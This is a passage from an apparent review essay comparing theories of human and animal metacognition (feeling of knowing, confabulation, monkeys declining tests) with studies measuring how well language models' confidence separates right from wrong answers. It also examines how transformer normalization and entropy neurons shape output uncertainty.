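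Later evidence does provide new information, so it is the more serious alternative. Fleming and Daw reply that people detect some errors too quickly for continued accumulation to explain. They also argue that with a perfect running total, the act of choosing would not affect confidence, because the total already includes all the evidence behind the choice. But they acknowledge that the choice becomes informative again if earlier evidence fades. A single total that gradually loses earlier evidence could therefore also produce the effect.

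Their framework treats all these possibilities as special cases that differ in their amounts of noise and correlation. This makes it useful for comparing theories but hard to refute. The findings on errors are much stronger evidence against a pure readout than for two parallel signals.

### The prediction for a language model

If a language model evaluates its answers in this way, a signal of whether the answer is correct should form after the answer appears in the text. Transformers could do this because the answer becomes part of the input. At later positions, the network can process the question again along with the answer. There is no new evidence about the question, but this later processing may use knowledge that the model did not use to produce the answer.

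The signal should help predict which answers are correct even when the answer probabilities are already known, whereas the readout account predicts that nothing beyond those probabilities will help. The signal should also identify some answers as more likely wrong than right, including answers that the model ranked first. Top-ranked answers must be included because the software sometimes picks a less probable token at random, and the token's low probability could then reveal the error without a second evaluation, much as people can detect a slip of the hand.

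This view makes two more testable predictions. Confidence should separate right answers from wrong ones better when the experimenter asks for it after the answer rather than before. Disabling the parts of the network that carry the confidence signal should make confidence less accurate without changing the answers, as silencing the orbitofrontal cortex did in rats.

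## The view that self-knowledge is inferred from cues

The readout and second-order accounts both begin with a decision already made. But people also judge what they know when they have no answer to evaluate. Someone who can't recall the capital of a small country may still be sure they would recognize it on a list. Psychologists call this the feeling of knowing, and they disagree about whether it comes from inspecting memory or from guessing what it contains.

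### Two accounts of the feeling of knowing

Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, had people predict whether they would recognize answers they had failed to recall. In two experiments, with 22 and 16 people, the predictions were fairly accurate. Hart proposed that people have a memory monitor, which detects that an item is in memory even when they cannot retrieve it. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares such a monitor to the directory of a computer disk, which lists the files without opening them. The monitor would save people from searching for things they never learnt.

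Koriat argues that people have no internal directory of what they know, so they have to start searching memory to find out. Even a failed search brings things to mind, such as a first letter or a related name. If a lot comes to mind, or comes easily, people feel that they know the answer. They can't check directly whether these fragments are right, so wrong ones should strengthen the feeling too. If the feeling came from a monitor that detects the right answer, wrong fragments should not strengthen it.

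Earlier experiments had counted only the correct fragments, which assumes that people can tell which ones are correct. Koriat counted the incorrect ones too. Thirty students memorized strings of four consonants, such as FKDR, one at a time. They spent about 18 seconds naming ink colours, then reported as many of the letters as they could. They earned a point for each correct letter but lost all the points for that string if they reported a single wrong one, which discouraged guessing. They then rated, from 0 to 100, their chances of picking out the string from eight options.

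| Letters reported | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average feeling of knowing | 18 | 21 | 40 | 64 | 88 |
| Strings recognized | 12% | 53% | 51% | 70% | 90% |

Koriat then compared trials that had the same number of correct letters but different numbers of wrong ones. When students reported more wrong letters, their feeling of knowing was stronger in 19 of 20 comparisons, but their recognition was worse in 15 of 19. On two trials, students mistakenly reported all four letters of the previous string, and their ratings averaged 90.

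The result is hard to explain if the feeling comes only from a monitor, though a monitor could still contribute alongside the fragments. Koriat found a similar pattern with general knowledge in *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing* (1995). The feeling was stronger for questions that tended to bring some answer to mind, whether or not people later recognized the right one.

Another cue, besides fragments, is the familiarity of the question, which can make people feel that they know the answer before they have searched for it. *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics* (Koriat and Levy-Sadot, 2001) proposes that familiarity acts first, and that what comes to mind matters only if the question seems familiar enough to prompt a search.

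### Cues that change the feeling and not the performance

*Will Monkeys Wager Differently as a Function of Stimulus Fluency* (Beran and Friedlein, 2025) describes a 2008 study in which Rhodes and Castel gave people words to memorize in large or small type. People judged that they had learnt the large words better, but they recalled both kinds equally well. They may have relied on how easy the large words felt to take in, or on a belief that large print is memorable, but in either case they were not judging by the strength of the memory.

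People can also use cues that they never notice. In *Subjective experience of difficulty depends on multiple cues*, Desender, Van Opstal and Van den Bussche (2017) had 31 people press a key to show which way an arrow pointed, then say whether responding had felt more or less difficult. Just before each arrow, a smaller one flashed for 34 milliseconds, pointing the same way or the opposite way. The main arrow covered it so well that people could not report its direction better than chance. Yet among correct responses, people called 85% easy when the hidden arrow pointed the same way as the main one and 57% when it pointed the opposite way.

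People's own speed and repetition also affected how difficult a response felt. They called 77% of responses easy when they pressed the same key as on the previous trial, and 70% when they switched. These cues were sensible, since people were slower and made more errors when the arrows conflicted. Three days of training changed how much people relied on conflict and speed, which suggests that they learn from experience which cues to trust. However, the study measured only how difficult a response felt, and a response can feel difficult without seeming wrong.

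### Why an inferred judgement can still be right

Wrong letters misled Koriat's students, but the students still judged their chances well overall because 89% of the letters they reported were correct. When one string brought more letters to mind than another, the extra letters were nearly always right, so the number of letters was a good guide to how well the students had learnt the string.

A crude rule can work for the same reason. Suppose a contestant takes a quiz of 100 questions, then a multiple-choice test on the same questions with four options each. They feel that they know the answer whenever anything comes to mind, which happens on 60 questions. If 54 of those answers are right and the contestant sticks with them on the test, they will score 90% on these questions. They will guess on the other 40 and score about 25%. The feeling of knowing is then an excellent predictor of the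 test results, even though the contestant never checked whether an answer was correct.

The result can reverse if the quiz is full of questions like "What is the capital of Australia?", to which many people wrongly answer Sydney. If only 6 of the 60 answers the contestant feels they know are right, they will score 10% on those questions and 25% on the rest. Koriat observed such a reversal in the 1970s, when people matched pairs of opposites in their own language with pairs in unfamiliar ones. Their ratings rose with accuracy on items that most people got right, but fell as accuracy rose on items that most people got wrong.

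*Our Knowledge of Our Own Knowledge* (Koriat, 1995) argues that the accuracy of self-knowledge is largely a by-product of the accuracy of knowledge. Even if someone's confidence reliably separates their right answers from their wrong ones on ordinary questions, this can't show that they have direct access to what they know. Questions with a tempting wrong answer are a better test of whether they do.

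### Reading one's own mind as one reads other people's

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued more broadly that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. In their view, people explain their actions by applying a theory about what usually causes such behaviour, much as an onlooker would.

In their best-known example, researchers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked shoppers which was the best quality. People chose the pair furthest to the right almost four times as often as the pair furthest to the left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. In a related study, Nisbett and Bellows had people assess a job applicant from a file and say which details had influenced them. People who had not seen the file guessed much the same influences.

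The philosopher Peter Carruthers has turned this idea into a general theory. He argues that people work out their own thoughts with the same faculty they use to work out other people's. They have more evidence about themselves, including inner speech and mental images, but they still have to interpret it. He thinks people have direct access to their sensations and images but not to their judgements or decisions. The theory fits the finding by Nicholson and others that thinking about someone else's mind interferes with people's confidence ratings.

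Carruthers relies heavily on confabulation, in which people sincerely give a false explanation of their own behaviour. Some of the most striking cases come from patients whose brain hemispheres were surgically disconnected to treat epilepsy. An experimenter shows the word "walk" to the right hemisphere only, and the patient gets up. The left hemisphere, which usually controls speech, has not seen the word. Yet when the experimenter asks why he got up, the patient may say that he is going to get a Coke. This explanation seems to him no different from any other he gives for his actions. Carruthers therefore argues that people's impression of knowing their own minds directly is no evidence that they do.

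Defenders of direct access reply that the usual source of knowledge was missing in these cases, so they show that people fill such gaps with interpretation, not that people always interpret. Critics who reanalysed the job-applicant data found clear evidence that participants had some access to their reasons. Another problem is that such studies measure influence as a difference between groups who read different files, which no participant could observe. Ericsson and Simon argued in the 1980s that people can report their thoughts accurately under the right conditions, particularly when they think aloud during a task. Nisbett and Wilson themselves accepted that people have private knowledge of what they are attending to or feeling.

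The evidence from confabulation also mostly concerns people's beliefs about what caused their choices. A shopper who is wrong about why she preferred a pair of stockings can still be right about how strongly she preferred it. Judging confidence in an answer is more like judging the strength of a preference than explaining its cause, so these studies support the cue-based account less than Koriat's experiments do.

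### Animals that decline a test

Animals can't confabulate explanations, so their behaviour might settle the matter. Hampton's *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* describes a 2001 experiment that remains one of the best attempts. Monkeys saw a picture and, after a delay, had to find it among several others. On some trials they had to take this test, and on others they could choose, before it appeared, whether to take it. A correct answer earned a favourite food, while declining guaranteed a less attractive one.

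The monkeys were more accurate on tests they had accepted than on tests they had to take, so they were declining tests when their memory was poor. They also declined more often after longer delays. When the experimenter left out the picture, so that there was nothing to remember, they declined the great majority of tests.

Sceptics think that simple learning can produce this kind of behaviour. Their argument is clearest for an earlier experiment, in which a dolphin pressed one paddle for a tone of 2,100 hertz and another for any lower tone. A third paddle let it skip to an easy trial, and it used this mostly when the tone was close to 2,100 hertz. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, an error is worth −1, and skipping is worth 0.4. Answering is then worth 0.8 on average for a tone that the dolphin gets right 90% of the time, but only 0.2 for one it gets right 60% of the time. A dolphin that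 has learnt these averages will skip the second tone without judging its own state of mind.

Experimenters can try to block such learning by withholding feedback on individual trials. Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals*, gave monkeys their rewards and penalties only after a block of trials, and in a different order from the trials themselves. The monkeys still avoided the hardest trials. But Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?*, showed that a simple model of reinforcement learning reproduces the main results. Delayed feedback doesn't rule out learned values altogether, because an animal may carry over what it has learnt from similar, easier stimuli.

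Hampton considers two further explanations. An animal may notice its own hesitation and respond to that. Or the two responses may simply compete, since an animal that knows the answer goes straight for it, and one that doesn't has time to do something else. Different experiments exclude different explanations:

| Experiment | Learned response to the stimulus | Response to own hesitation | Competing responses |
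|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin judges tones | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Monkeys look into tubes for food if they did not see where it went | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible |
| Monkeys bet on an answer they have just given | Ruled out | Possible | Ruled out |
| Monkeys accept or decline a memory test in advance | Ruled out | Unlikely | Ruled out |

The last experiment does best because the monkeys saw new pictures every day and chose before the test appeared, so they could not have been reacting to their own hesitation over it. Hampton tentatively concludes that they were assessing their own memory. But as with Kiani and Shadlen's sure bets, a monkey may only have learnt to respond to an internal state, in this case a faint memory. It need not know that the state is a memory or that a faint one leads to mistakes.

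Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, report a consensus that simple associative learning can't fully explain what apes and some macaques do. They describe remaining objections, including Carruthers and Williams's proposal that animals are reacting to risk. They also question the standard that animals must meet, because if people judge their own knowledge from external cues, an animal that does the same is no less metacognitive than a person.

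On that view, animals' mistakes may be more informative than their successes. In 2017, Ferrigno and others found that macaques bet more on their memory of pictures that were easier to see, even though they remembered those pictures no better, which resembles the illusion with large type. Beran and Friedlein did not find this in their own capuchins and macaques, but most of those monkeys bet much the same amount on every trial, so their bets could hardly have revealed an illusion.

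### An outsider with the same cues

A language model that declines hard questions raises the same problem as the dolphin, since it may have learnt in training that certain kinds of question go badly. The cue-based account suggests two better tests. One is to look for misplaced confidence. The account predicts that familiar wording, or relevant details that point to a wrong answer, will make the model more confident even when they don't improve its accuracy.

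The other test compares a person's predictions about their own performance with those of an outsider, such as an examiner who predicts a student's mistakes from the exam paper. Hampton points out that the outsider does about as well as the person when both rely on public facts. The person has an advantage only if they can consult something private, for instance by trying to recall the title of a particular book.

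For a language model, the public cues include the topic, the length of the question and how obscure its names are. But some of Koriat's cues are private, because nobody else can tell what came to mind during a person's memory search or how easily it came. The nearest equivalent in a model may be its token probabilities, which a reader of the text doesn't see. A model could therefore judge its answers better than a reader, or another model, that sees only the question and answer, and still be inferring its confidence from cues. A fair test would compare the model with an outsider who has the same cues, including any token probabilities the model uses, and who has learnt how those cues relate to whether the model's past answers were correct. On the cue-based account, that outsider should judge whether the model's answers are correct about as well as the model does.

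## How well models' confidence separates right answers from wrong

The five accounts offer different explanations of how confidence could be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Before applying them to language models, researchers need to know whether models' confidence differs in this way, and by how much. The most ambitious claim is that large models can judge their own answers without special training, on anything from trivia to programming, and that larger models do this better.

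### Where the claim comes from

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested four models from the AI company Anthropic, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Nearly all their tests used models trained only to predict text, without the further training that produces a chatbot.

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" first tested models on multiple-choice questions, taking the probability a model gave each answer's letter as its confidence in that answer. The largest model was well calibrated on a wide range of subjects, even on a test built around common misconceptions. But replacing the last option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration much worse, and the model chose the new option too rarely. That option requires the model to judge whether any of the other answers is true,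 rather than only compare them.

Next, the model wrote its own answers to trivia questions, arithmetic problems, programming tasks and other problems, and judged whether each answer was correct. Its confidence was the probability it gave to "True". Answers that scored above 50% were much more likely to be right than its answers overall, and the difference was larger for larger models. Without solved examples in the prompt, the scores were badly calibrated but still separated right answers from wrong ones.

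Finally, the team trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would know the answer. They sampled 30 answers to each question and gave the model an extra output that learnt to predict the share that were right. The AUROC here is the chance that a question the model usually gets right has a higher score than one it usually gets wrong. These are the results for the largest model:

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four kinds |
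|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Missing last word of a passage | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Programming | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Maths word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

A model that had learnt to predict its success only on trivia also predicted it well on arithmetic. On missing-word questions, its predictions were not much better than chance, and it gave almost all of the questions low scores. Its scores on new tasks were often poorly calibrated, even when they separated the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong fairly well.

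The scores did change appropriately with new information. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dated from 2013, the predicted chance of a correct answer was 18%. It rose to 78% when the prompt included an encyclopedia article with the answer, although the training had not included any such articles.

### What later models score

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews AUROCs from many studies. In one of them, Farquhar and others measured how closely repeated answers agreed in meaning, and got an average AUROC of 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. In the review's own simulation, a model that is wrong 25% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.71 must withhold 52% of its right answers to cut its error rate to 5%. This loss becomes negligible only at an AUROC of about 0.95.

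Some 2026 models come closer to that. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) measured the confidence of six "decision models" by the probability each gave its chosen option on about 1,270 questions. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.784 to 0.901, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions scored 0.895. When GPT-6 Luna Decisions gave its answer a probability of at least 90%, it was wrong 2.7% of the time, compared with 10.8% for a model called Solar Decide.

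Stated confidence can be much less informative. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.68 for small open models. The models gave the highest possible confidence to 87–97% of their answers, so the little separation there was came from the rest.

Models' confidence also does not always become more reliable as the models improve. Liu and colleagues describe a study of digit puzzles in which longer reasoning helped models solve the problems but made their confidence worse at predicting their mistakes. In some model families, the smallest reasoning models judged their own answers most accurately.

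### Allowing for how good the model is at the task

These AUROCs are hard to compare because they come from tasks of different difficulty. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, addressed this by using meta-d′ as psychologists designed it to be used, for choices between two kinds of stimulus. Three models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The first task used 20,000 sentences and the others 10,000 each.

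| Task | Model | d′ | Meta-d′ | Meta-d′/d′ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
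| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

GPT-5's AUROC falls from 0.87 on the first task to 0.73 on the second, but its efficiency, meta-d′/d′, hardly changes, so the fall mostly reflects a harder task rather than a loss of self-knowledge. The two measures can also rank models in opposite orders. For example, DeepSeek on the first task has a higher AUROC than Mistral on the second, but a lower efficiency.

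Coarse ratings also lower the AUROC. On the third task, Mistral used essentially two of the five confidence levels. Most pairs of right and wrong answers therefore had the same rating, which pulls the AUROC towards 0.5. Meta-d′ is less affected because it allows for extreme cut-offs between ratings.

All nine ratios are below 1, so on this measure the models' confidence ratings lose some of the information behind their answers. There are few good comparisons with people. Liu and colleagues cite experiments in which commercial models separated their right answers from their wrong ones better than people did, for example when predicting American football results, but such experiments tend to use fewer than 50 items. In one of these studies, people could adjust their confidence afterwards to reflect how they had done, but the models had trouble doing so.

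### Questions without two answers

Most questions that people put to language models don't offer two options. Some researchers therefore cut multiple-choice questions down to two, but this changes which mistakes a model makes. Suppose a model gives 40% to A, 35% to B, 15% to C and 10% to D, and B is correct. With all four options, it answers A and is wrong. Now suppose the experimenter keeps only two options and the probabilities stay in proportion. Given B and C, the model answers B with 70% confidence and is right. Given A and B, it answers A with 53% confidence and is still wrong. An experimenter who chooses at random which wrong option to keep will remove A two times out of three, and the model will then answer correctly.

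Another approach treats "right" and "wrong" as the two kinds of stimulus. Cacioli (2026) used this approach in an early version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* but later abandoned it. The model never chooses between "right" and "wrong", so both d′ and meta-d′ have to come from the same table of confidence and correctness. Their ratio then stays near 1 however well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

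Cacioli instead measured how much of the uncertainty about an answer's correctness the confidence score removes:

efficiency = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

H is the entropy of correctness, or how uncertain someone would be about whether an answer is right before seeing the confidence. I is how much seeing the confidence reduces that uncertainty on average. Ada, who gave every answer 70%, would score 0, and Ben, whose two confidence levels perfectly separated his right answers from his wrong ones, would score 1.

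Cacioli tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, measuring confidence as the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer. On trivia at a temperature of 1, AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.85, but even the best model's confidence removed only 30% of the uncertainty about whether an answer was right. Keeping only the half of the answers with the highest confidence still raised that model's accuracy from 48% to 74%.

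The early version had also reported that less accurate models had more informative confidence. That result came largely from faulty marking, which makes an AUROC unreliable. The automatic marker often rejected correct answers that appeared inside longer sentences, and it missed 53% of one wordy model's correct answers. After Cacioli corrected the marking, the pattern weakened on one set of questions and disappeared on the other.

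### The effect of the rating scale

When a model writes its confidence as a number, the choice of scale also affects the result. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for confidence on scales that differed in their limits and number of points. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most common numbers made up 78–92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% of questions and was right on only 79% of those.

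Dai and Wang's version of meta-d′ measures how well ratings above a high cut-off separate right answers from wrong ones. Their d′ also comes from the ratings, so their efficiency ratios are not comparable with those in the table above. The scores for GPT-5.2 show the effect of the scale:

| Scale | Separation score |
|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 1.68 |
| 0 to 20 | 1.92 |
| 0 to 100 | 1.84 |
| 60 to 100 | 1.38 |
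| 3 to 38 | 1.45 |

The 0–20 scale worked best for all six models and for a seventh added as a check. If a model were only rounding the same internal estimate, a coarser scale could not add information. The improvement and the models' preference for round numbers both suggest that the scale influences which number a model gives. The preference persisted on unusual scales, and on the scale from 3 to 38 one model gave ratings well outside the limits 21% of the time. A difference of a few hundredths between two models may therefore reflect the prompt more than it reflects either model's self-knowledge.

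### Hard questions and wrong answers

A bigger problem, even with a good scale and accurate marking, is that a language model's answers vary for a different reason than a person's. In perception experiments, noise makes a person right on some viewings of the same pattern and wrong on others, and confidence can vary with that noise. A language model at a temperature of zero has no such noise, so researchers get variation by asking different questions. In Servajean and Servajean's experiment, for instance, each sentence was a separate trial, so the bell curves behind d′ largely describe differences between sentences.

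A model that can tell which questions are hard can therefore seem to know which of its answers are wrong. Suppose a model answers 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones, twice each. On the easy questions, it always gives 90% confidence and is right 95% of the time. On the hard ones, it always gives 40% confidence and is right 35% of the time.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 95 | 35 |
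| Wrong answers | 5 | 65 |
| Confidence | 90% | 40% |
| AUROC within the group | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Pairing each of the 130 right answers with each of the 70 wrong ones gives 9,100 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 95 × 65 = 6,175 of them, and the two are tied in another 2,750, which count as half. The AUROC is therefore (6,175 + 1,375) / 9,100, or 0.83. The model's confidence is also only five percentage points away from its accuracy in each group. But anyone who could sort the questions into easy and hard would get the same AUROC, because the model's confidence doesn't show which five easy answers are wrong or which 35 hard answers are right.

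Meta-d′ does not solve this problem, because its calculation assumes that all the questions are equally hard. If each question had two options, perfect self-monitoring at this model's overall accuracy of 65% would give an AUROC below 0.67, the limit given earlier for 70% accuracy. The model's AUROC is 0.83, so its self-monitoring would appear better than perfect.

Something similar seems to have happened in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026). GPT-4.1-nano, a small older model, read invented patient descriptions and chose between Alzheimer-type decline and cognitive problems due to depression. The descriptions varied in how strongly they favoured one diagnosis and in whether information was missing or contradictory. On the 108 trials that had a correct answer, accuracy was 93.5% and the AUROC was 0.876.

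All seven errors were in two of the twelve conditions, both with moderate evidence for Alzheimer-type decline. The model's average confidence in those two conditions was 73% and 69%, lower than in most others. Replacing every rating with the average for its condition would still give an AUROC of 0.86, so most of the separation could come from the model recognizing which kinds of case are difficult. Nazzal found higher confidence on correct trials after adjusting for the strength of the evidence and the quality of the information. But the adjustment treated evidence for the two diagnoses alike, even though the model made errors on only one of them.

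### Holding difficulty fixed

One remedy is to compare right and wrong answers only among equally hard questions. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) did this for four models on nine benchmarks, and stated confidence still had an average AUROC of 0.74. This is good evidence that models' confidence reflects more than general difficulty. The paper's own method of estimating confidence beat stated confidence by 0.08 on all questions but by 0.05 among equally hard ones, so some of its advantage came from recognizing hard questions.

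Matching difficulty can also show that a gap between AUROCs isn't just due to difficulty. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compared models' token probabilities on multiple-choice questions in English and in African languages. AUROCs were 0.15 to 0.20 lower in the African languages, even after controlling for difficulty.

The result depends on what counts as equally hard. If the difficulty score comes from other models' mistakes, a model can still do well by recognizing topics on which it is unusually weak. Kadavath and colleagues looked for this kind of knowledge by comparing two models with 12 billion parameters that had learnt from different text. They used trivia questions that only one of the two could answer:

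| | Questions only A got right | Questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
| A's average predicted chance of success | 46% | 41% |
| B's average predicted chance of success | 41% | 48% |

If both models had learnt only how hard questions are in general, they should have given higher scores to the same set of questions. Instead, each gave higher scores to the questions it could answer itself, but only by five to seven points. In a second test, both models learnt to predict which questions A would answer correctly and did equally well, but B was slightly better than A at predicting which ones B would answer correctly.

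Even this kind of self-knowledge is about the question rather than a particular answer to it. A stricter test compares several answers to the same question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) calculates an AUROC separately for each question that has both right and wrong answers, then averages the results. Differences in difficulty between questions can't raise this score, because each comparison is within a single question. However, the method needs a temperature above zero to produce different answers. That randomness enters when the model chooses a token, whereas perceptual noise is already in the evidence behind a person's choice.

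To get closer to that kind of noise, an experimenter could keep the temperature at zero and change features of the question that should not matter, such as the wording or the order of the options. Suppose a model gets 14 of 20 versions of a question right. If it gives 70% confidence every time, as Ada did, its AUROC is 0.5. If its confidence is higher on the 14 versions it gets right, that confidence carries some information about the individual answers. The experimenter would have to check that the changes are irrelevant, because a confusing rewording makes the question harder and brings back the original problem. Nazzal's three versions of each prompt were a small step in this direction, but seven errors are too few for such a test.

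## Whether normalization in a transformer represents uncertainty as it does in cortex

A high AUROC shows that a model's confidence carries information about its answers, but not where in the network that information comes from. One candidate is normalization, because transformers normalize their vectors at every layer, with equations much like those for V1. In cortex, normalization could represent uncertainty in two ways. The total response of a group of neurons rises with the strength of the evidence, and gain varies more when the evidence is weak. The first depends on the constant in the divisor and the second on noise in the divisor, so a transformer would need one of these to represent uncertainty in the same way.

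### Dividing by the size of the whole vector

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced LayerNorm to make neural networks train faster and more stably. It subtracts the mean μ from each number in a vector, then divides by the standard deviation s:

LayerNorm(x)ᵢ = γᵢ (xᵢ − μ) / √(s² + ε) + βᵢ

Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, found that networks did about as well without subtracting the mean, and ran faster. Their version, RMSNorm, divides by the root mean square:

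RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = γᵢ xᵢ / √(mean of xⱼ² + ε)

The model learns γ and β during training, and they stay fixed afterward. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the constant ε is about 0.00001 and only prevents division by zero. The guide also reports that the Llama, Mistral and Qwen models use RMSNorm.

If γ is 1 and ε is 0, squaring RMSNorm's output gives the cortical formula with an exponent of 2 and a constant of zero, apart from an overall scale. Ren, Liao and colleagues (2016) described LayerNorm similarly in *Normalizing the Normalizers*. In their scheme, LayerNorm differs from divisive normalization because it pools over the whole layer instead of a neighbourhood and has no constant.

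The missing constant has a large effect, as the two-unit example from V1 shows:

| Input | Divisive normalization with a constant of 10 | RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 2 | 0.40 and 0.10 | 1.37 and 0.34 |
| 80 and 20 | 0.73 and 0.18 | 1.37 and 0.34 |

RMSNorm gives the same output for both inputs, so the next layer receives no information about their difference in size. The constant ε is far too small to change this in practice. For example, a vector of 1,024 numbers with a length of 320 has a mean square of 100, which is ten million times ε. Zhang and Sennrich think this insensitivity to size is why LayerNorm works so well.

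The vector's size survives in the residual stream because each layer normalizes a copy and adds its output to the original. The larger the vector, the less a given later addition can change its direction. Adding 6 to the second number changes (8, 2) to (8, 8), an even split, but changes (80, 20) only to (80, 26).

A network could also restore the constant by holding one number in the vector fixed. With the third number fixed at 10, RMSNorm turns (8, 2, 10) into (1.07, 0.27, 1.34) and (80, 20, 10) into (1.67, 0.42, 0.21). The first two outputs grow with the strength of the input, as responses do in V1.

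Raw vector size is a poor guide to uncertainty. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) describes how the first token of a text gets a vector close to ten times as long as the others. Researchers link this to the token's role as a default target for attention heads, which is unrelated to how hard the text is to predict. *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (2026) found that vector size in small models depends mainly on the model's design. Higher uncertainty went with larger changes in the vector from one token to the next, but a long vector did not imply an uncertain prediction.

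### What softmax keeps and loses

Softmax is also a form of divisive normalization. The drives are the exponentiated logits, the exponent is 1/T, and there is no constant.

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so evidence that raises every option's logit equally doesn't change the probabilities. Logits of (2, 1) and (12, 11) both give the top option 73%. Doubling (2, 1) to (4, 2) raises that to 88%, because it doubles the difference.

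If the divisor included a constant of 10, logits of (2, 1) would give probabilities of 37% and 14%, leaving half the probability unassigned, while logits of (12, 11) would leave almost none. The constant would act like a third option with a fixed logit of 2.3. In a real model, the thousands of other tokens in the vocabulary can take up probability in the same way.

| | Model of V1 | RMSNorm | Softmax |
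|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Drives, which are never negative | Numbers in a vector | Exponentiated logits |
| Constant in the divisor | Large enough to matter | About 0.00001 | None |
| Pool | A group of neurons | The whole vector | The whole vocabulary |
| Change that has no effect | None | Multiplying every number by the same positive factor | Adding the same amount to every logit |

RMSNorm and softmax each divide everything in the pool by one shared number, so neither has an equivalent of the weakly inhibited units that determine confidence in the tuned inhibition model.

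### Neurons that write where the output matrix does not read

The final normalization, just before the output matrix, gives every vector the same length, apart from the fixed scaling by γ. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) shows that a model's outputs must therefore lie on the surface of a high-dimensional ellipse. So a model can express greater certainty only by changing the final vector's direction, for example by putting more of the fixed length into directions that strongly affect the logits.

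Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found neurons that do the opposite. Each neuron in a feed-forward network adds a fixed output vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. Katz and Belinkov had noticed that some neurons in GPT-2 had long output vectors but hardly seemed to affect the logits. This was odd because training usually penalizes large weights, so weights that do nothing should shrink. Gurnee and others later found the same neurons and named them entropy neurons, because raising their activation had an unusually large effect on the output's entropy, which measures how widely its probabilities are spread.

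Stolfo and colleagues traced the effect to the final normalization. The output matrix of GPT-2 Small turns a vector of 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, but about a dozen directions in its input have almost no effect on the logits. Entropy neurons write almost entirely in these directions. They make the vector longer without directly changing the logits, and the normalization layer then divides the whole vector by its greater length, which shrinks every logit.

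Suppose the vector initially has no component in the ignored directions and produces logits of (4, 2, 0). An added component a times as long as the original vector multiplies the total length by √(1 + a²), so the logits shrink by that factor:

| Ignored component, relative to the original vector | Logits | Top probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 2, 0 | 87% |
| 1 | 2.8, 1.4, 0 | 77% |
| 1.7 | 2, 1, 0 | 67% |
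| 3 | 1.3, 0.6, 0 | 55% |

To halve the logits, the added component must be √3 (about 1.7) times as long as the original vector. This has the same effect as raising the temperature from 1 to 2, and it doesn't change how the tokens are ranked.

This is the best case for a real parallel with cortex. The ignored component acts like the constant in divisive normalization, except that the network can adjust it for each token. The parallel with gain variability is weaker, because in Hénaff and colleagues' model of V1 a larger divisor makes gain less variable and is associated with less uncertainty, whereas in the transformer it makes the output more uncertain.

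### Testing the mechanism by ablation

To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues fixed one neuron at a time at its average activation and measured how much the model's loss changed. The loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so it is large when the model confidently predicted a different token. They measured the change once with the final normalization adjusting to the altered vector as usual, and once with its divisor held at the original value, so that the neuron could affect the logits only directly.

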